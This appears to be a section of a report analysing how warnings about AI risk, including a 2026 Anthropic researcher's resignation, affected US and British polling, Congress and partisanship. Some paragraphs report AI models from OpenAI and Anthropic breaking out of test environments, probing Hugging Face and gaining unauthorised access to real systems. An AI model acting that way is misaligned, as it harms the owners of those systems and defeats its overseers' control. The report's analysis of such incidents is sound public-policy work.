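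Changes in the priority people give AI are even harder to measure, because so few people start with it near the top of their list. The figure was 6% in The Argument's poll. To detect a rise to 8%, the charity would need about 2,550 people in each group to answer the final survey.

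## Public warnings and incidents, and how opinion responded

Outside an experiment, it is hard to isolate how a warning about AI affects public opinion. A famous open letter or resignation reaches everyone at once, along with other news, so there is no control group. The best substitute is a poll question asked in the same words shortly before and after the warning. Such questions are rare because pollsters tend to ask about human extinction after it is already in the news.

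### Earlier letters, books and films

In January 2015, Hawking, Musk and many AI researchers signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute that called for research on keeping AI safe and beneficial. In March 2023, the institute published a stronger letter, which asked AI companies to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, for at least six months. The companies did not pause. That May, the heads of several leading companies signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In October 2025, the institute released a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed it could be built safely and the public strongly supported building it.

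The Future of Life Institute also published a poll that October, in which just under two-thirds of Americans supported an immediate pause. It questioned people between 29 September and 5 October, before the statement came out, so the results do not show how the public responded to the statement.

Better evidence comes from Britain in 2023, when YouGov found that 64% of Britons wanted the government to make realistic contingency plans for threats from robots and AI, up from 44% a year earlier and 27% in 2016. The share who saw AI as a top threat to human survival also rose by ten percentage points. Either the letters published that year or ChatGPT, then in its first full year of public use, could have caused the rise. Support for contingency plans had already been growing by about three points a year from 2016 to 2022.

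The same year's warnings did not change what Britons first thought of when they considered AI. That November, the British government hosted an international AI Safety Summit amid front-page stories about the end of humanity. According to YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic*, only 18% said they thought first of the risk to humanity's survival, while 50% thought first of everyday matters such as jobs. Both figures had essentially not changed since an earlier survey. Many people evidently wanted the government to prepare for dangerous AI, but still associated AI first with work.

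Americans were also taking the danger fairly seriously by 2023, when YouGov asked how concerned they were about nine things that might end the human race. About two-thirds were at least somewhat concerned about nuclear weapons and about world war, and just over half about a pandemic and about climate change. AI came fifth, just ahead of an act of God (42%) and an asteroid (37%). Zhang and Dafoe's respondents had put AI near the bottom of a longer list in 2018, though they were rating likelihood and impact, not concern.

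A book's effect is harder to find in a national poll. If a book about AI sold half a million copies in the United States and frightened every reader, it would change the minds of about 0.2% of adults, far too few for a poll to detect. Its readers might influence journalists and politicians, but that would take years to show up in public opinion. Surveys of readers or audiences, like the one at Harvard, can detect smaller changes, but only among people who chose to read or attend. Research on films has the same problem.

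### The warnings of September 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. One target was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. According to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026), both companies said they were pausing some evaluations while they added monitoring and other safeguards.

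On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic and leaving the industry. He had worked for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and wrote that they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, notes that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure to compete, but did not call it fake. He said researchers could see the dangers but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not be making this decision alone.

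The next day, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), replied that Coxon was right. Hubinger still worked for the company, which made him harder to dismiss as a bitter former employee. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, a personal judgement rather than a calculated figure, and said that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan" for aligning superintelligence.

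Coxon's posts had 142 million views on X within about 36 hours, according to Axios. Fortune reported that they reached more than 100 million people, which is probably too high. X counts a view whenever a post appears on someone's screen, so one person can account for several views, and many users will have scrolled past. Newspapers and television then carried the story to people who do not use X.

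Members of Congress responded within a day. Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, said the companies were in a "blind race to build a death machine first". Representative Ted Lieu, also a Democrat, renewed his campaign for an AI "kill switch", and Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, arranged to brief other senators on the dangers. Even Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican and one of Washington's most vocal advocates of beating China at AI, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said guardrails were necessary.

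By 12 September, Cruz was sponsoring a bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and John Thune, a fellow Republican. The bill would let federal regulators demand safety tests and block any model that created a catastrophic risk, such as helping someone to make biological weapons. The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits Coxon's letter with achieving what a decade of hearings had not. Cruz had spent the previous year trying to stop states from regulating AI, and had lost in the Senate by 99 votes to 1.

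According to the same article, Congress had ignored earlier insiders, including Hinton. That is too strong, since the article also mentions private AI forums that more than 60 senators attended, and more than 150 AI bills in a single recent Congress. None of those bills became law, however, so the new bill was a modest achievement until it passed.

Reports differ on why this warning succeeded where others had not. The News International credits Hubinger's confirmation. Axios attributes the reaction to Coxon's tone and timing, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had been saying similar things for years. Washington was also still rattled by the Hugging Face incident. All of this happened within a few weeks, so the effects cannot be separated.

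### What the polls before and after show

The most useful repeated question comes from the Quinnipiac University Poll, which has asked Americans three times whether AI will do more harm or more good in their day-to-day lives:

| Effect of AI on day-to-day life | April 2025 | March 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More harm than good | 44% | 55% | 53% |
| More good than harm | 38% | 34% | 34% |
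| No opinion | 18% | 11% | 13% |

Opinion of AI had worsened well before Coxon resigned. The 11-point rise in expected harm came between Quinnipiac's polls of April 2025 and 19–23 March 2026. Over the same period, the share who thought AI would reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% to 70%, and the share who thought it would harm education more than help it rose from 54% to 64%. Someone who compared only April 2025 with September 2026 might attribute to the warnings a change that had happened months earlier.

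Expected harm fell by two points between March and September, which is too little to distinguish from chance. The March poll had a margin of error of 3.3 points, and if the September poll's was similar, the margin for the change is about 4.7 points. The true change could therefore have been anything from a fall of nearly seven points to a rise of nearly three.

However, this question is not about the danger Coxon described. A nurse might decide in September that AI could wipe out humanity and still expect it to help with her paperwork. Quinnipiac also asked about human survival in September, and 73% were concerned. Its March release reports only a broader question, in which 80% were very or somewhat concerned about AI. The difference doesn't show that concern fell, because people can be concerned about AI for many reasons besides human survival.

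Other pollsters measured fear of catastrophe soon after the resignation. Public First surveyed 2,064 US adults online for the news outlet Politico between 13 and 15 September, five to seven days after Coxon's posts. As The Express Tribune reports, they judged the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity as follows:

| Risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | Share of US adults |
|---|---|
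| Almost certain | 17% |
| Significant | 20% |
| Moderate | 26% |

When asked what should happen next, 48% of respondents said AI was "good enough" and developers should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted them to continue because advanced AI could bring significant benefits.

In September, 37% called the risk of extinction either significant or almost certain. Jain reported that 27% of voters had thought extinction likely about three and a half months earlier. The ten-point difference could come entirely from the questions, because a person can call a one in ten chance of extinction significant without thinking extinction likely.

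Alarming poll results had also appeared long before September. Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things* describes a 2025 poll by Yahoo and YouGov as showing that most Americans thought AI would one day destroy humanity.

CBS News published its own poll on 18 September. It found worry about AI models acting on their own and some optimism, especially about scientific advances, but more pessimism. Without an earlier poll that used the same questions, we can't tell whether the warnings had changed Americans' minds.

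YouGov did report a change, describing concerns about AI as "rising quickly" based on a poll it ran with The Economist from 18 to 21 September. It also published findings from Britain after the same week of warnings, under the headline *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*. These findings could be consistent with Quinnipiac's result, since people may become more worried about AI in general without expecting more harm in their daily lives.

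Even a real rise in September would be hard to attribute to Coxon and Hubinger, because the Hugging Face incident had come first and more news about it was still emerging. On 16 September, the day after Public First finished its interviews, The Express Tribune carried a report that OpenAI's agents had been probing Hugging Face for weaknesses two months before the main hack. Someone who became more worried that week might have been reacting to the incident instead.

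To isolate the effect of the resignation, a pollster would have had to ask about extinction in the first days of September and again a week later in the same words. Weekly polls could do this in future if they included the question every week, even when AI was not in the news.

### Focusing events

Political scientists use the theory of "focusing events" to explain why an incident can change politics when years of argument have not. Thomas Birkland developed the theory in *After Disaster* (1997), where he studied events such as earthquakes, hurricanes and oil spills. He defines a focusing event as sudden and fairly rare. It does harm or reveals that greater harm is possible, and the harm falls on a particular place or group. The public and officials learn of it at about the same time, so officials cannot deal with it quietly.

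Such an event changes politics by helping people who already wanted change. In March 1989, the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled millions of gallons of oil off Alaska. Congress had been arguing for more than a decade about who should pay for oil spills, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990. Pictures of oil-covered birds had made it much harder to oppose making polluters pay.

The Hugging Face incident fits this definition fairly well. It was sudden, had an identifiable victim and suggested that a more capable system could do worse. Coxon's resignation fits less well, because it harmed nobody and revealed no new event. It may have influenced opinion by helping people understand what the summer's incidents meant.

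Congress behaved much as the theory predicts. Lieu was reviving an old proposal, and Sanders had already called for a moratorium on data centres and a ban on superintelligence. Cruz, by contrast, seems to have moved towards regulation. The theory also explains how Congress could react so strongly when Quinnipiac found so little change in public opinion. Legislators don't need to wait for opinion to move if most voters are already worried and an event gives them a reason to act.

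Attention usually fades after a focusing event. In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described how the public typically becomes alarmed about a problem, discovers how expensive it would be to solve, and gradually loses interest while the problem remains. Other events then replace it in the news. If AI follows this pattern, a law passed within months of an incident could last for decades, but a bill that stalls may have to wait for another incident.

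Public concern had not disappeared a month after the September news. In the AP-NORC poll that Ortutay and Sanders reported on 8 October, most adults thought AI was developing too fast. But we can't tell from the poll how much of the concern was caused by that news, and a month is too short to test whether attention will fade.

### The November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections on 3 November, but there is little sign that concern about AI was the reason. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), the publication Transformer judged that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. This fits pre-election polls, in which voters ranked the economy first.

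Transformer also found that campaign groups backed by the AI industry did poorly, while groups in favour of AI safety did well. That could mean voters preferred candidates who promised to regulate AI. But Democrats did well almost everywhere that year, so a group's record would also depend on how many Democrats it supported.

The clearest votes were about data centres. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) reports that voters sided against them in almost all of the local measures on the subject. CNBC counted 41 such measures in ten states. Local opposition was strong before the summer's incidents. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 65% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their community and 24% supported one. When interviewers offered opponents three possible reasons, 72% chose electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. The measures show that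 AI can motivate people to vote when it affects their bills, but they are weak evidence of fear of advanced AI.

### Whether warnings divide people by party

Raising awareness could do harm if it turned AI risk into a partisan issue. If believing in the danger became a sign of being a Democrat, as has happened to some extent with climate change, Republicans might reject new evidence because of who presented it, and laws that need support from both parties would fail.

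YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows that the share of American liberals concerned that AI would cause the end of humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026. Among conservatives, the share barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Public warnings during those three years apparently persuaded many liberals but had no net effect on conservatives.

The warnings may not have caused this difference. Between 2023 and 2026, the presidency passed from a Democrat to Donald Trump, a Republican who championed AI development and dismissed warnings about extinction. Voters often adopt the views of their own party's leaders or oppose those of the other party's. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% of adults disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, and liberals who distrusted him had reason to worry more. Who gave the warnings may also have mattered, since Engagious (2026)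 found that warnings from AI executives had little effect on conservatives.

How divided the parties look also depends on the question. The surveys below used different measures of political allegiance, so the gaps are only roughly comparable:

| Answer | Left | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned that a technology will end the human race (YouGov) | 46% of Democrats | 37% of Republicans | 9 points |
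| At least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity (The Express Tribune) | 70% of Harris voters | 60% of Trump voters | 10 points |
| Very or somewhat concerned about AI (Quinnipiac University Poll, March) | 89% of Democrats | 78% of Republicans | 11 points |
| Pause AI development (The Express Tribune) | 58% of Harris voters | 44% of Trump voters | 14 points |
| Concerned about AI ending humanity (YouGov) | 61% of liberals | 44% of conservatives | 17 points |
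| Very concerned about AI (Quinnipiac University Poll, March) | 49% of Democrats | 28% of Republicans | 21 points |

In Quinnipiac's March poll, large majorities of both parties were concerned about AI, but Democrats were far more likely to be very concerned. This difference in degree is less serious than a disagreement about whether there is a problem, but it could still affect how much effort politicians put into solving it.

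Voters in both parties also agree on some policies. The Institute for Family Studies (2026) polled voters three times in 2025 on whether the federal government should override state AI laws, and describes the opposition as overwhelming and bipartisan. In one poll, voters opposed including such a measure in the annual defence bill by three to one. Clearer Thinking found that people's politics had no statistically significant effect on their overall concern about AI. With only 403 participants, its study could have missed a modest difference, but probably not one as large as the gap between liberals and conservatives in YouGov's figures.

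Campaigners can choose their messengers and proposals to avoid a partisan split. Engagious tested proposals such as stronger export controls on AI chips and letting states pass their own safety laws, which may appeal to conservatives more than a new federal agency would.

### Fatalism, hype and an international race

A warning can also convince people that nothing can be done. Hubinger's message was frightening partly because he said Anthropic was not clearly on track to have a plan. Coxon described a similar fatalism among researchers, who kept working because they thought someone else would build the technology anyway. A voter who draws the same conclusion has no reason to write to a senator. This could partly explain the 25% of voters who told The Argument that extinction was likely but did not put AI among their top two issues.

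So far, expecting advanced AI does not seem to stop people from wanting to control it. The Future of Life Institute found in 2025 that half of Americans expected developers to build expert-level AI with minimal safeguards, and a majority expected superhuman AI too. Most of the same sample still supported a pause and strong regulation. Supporting a policy in a survey takes no effort, so these results do not show that people would act. The best precaution against discouraging people is probably to give them something specific to do, as Mileti and Peek's research on nuclear emergencies would suggest. For example, asking people to urge their senator to vote for a bill is less dispiriting than telling them there is a one in ten chance that everyone will die.

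Another worry is that warnings advertise AI. Coxon predicted "superhuman systems that can hack anything" when OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and an investor might hear the prediction as a sales pitch. Coxon denied that his post was a marketing stunt. In Politico's poll, 26% thought AI leaders gave such warnings to make their products seem more powerful or important, while about half thought the leaders sincerely believed the warnings.

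The accusation of hype is strongest when a company says that its product is dangerous but that no one else can be trusted to build it. It is weaker against Coxon, who left the industry, and against Hubinger, who admitted that his employer had no plan. People can also warn the public without boasting on a company's behalf, by describing what a system did, who was harmed and which safeguard failed.

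The most serious risk may be that governments hear the warnings and conclude they need to get the technology first. Chinese officials reportedly reacted this way to AlphaGo, and Trump has argued against slowing down because China might gain an advantage. Governments would have a strong reason to hurry if AI could give a rival control of every computer network in the world.

The reply is that fear of losing control, unlike fear of a rival's AI, gives governments no reason to race, because an American system that escaped control would threaten Americans as much as a Chinese one would. Both governments would then have a reason to agree on limits, if each could check that the other was keeping to them.

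Even a careful warning could speed up the race if a government accepts that advanced AI would be powerful but not that it would be hard to control. Cruz's reaction suggests this is not inevitable. He still wanted the United States to beat China, but after the September warnings he also wanted regulators to be able to block a dangerous American model.
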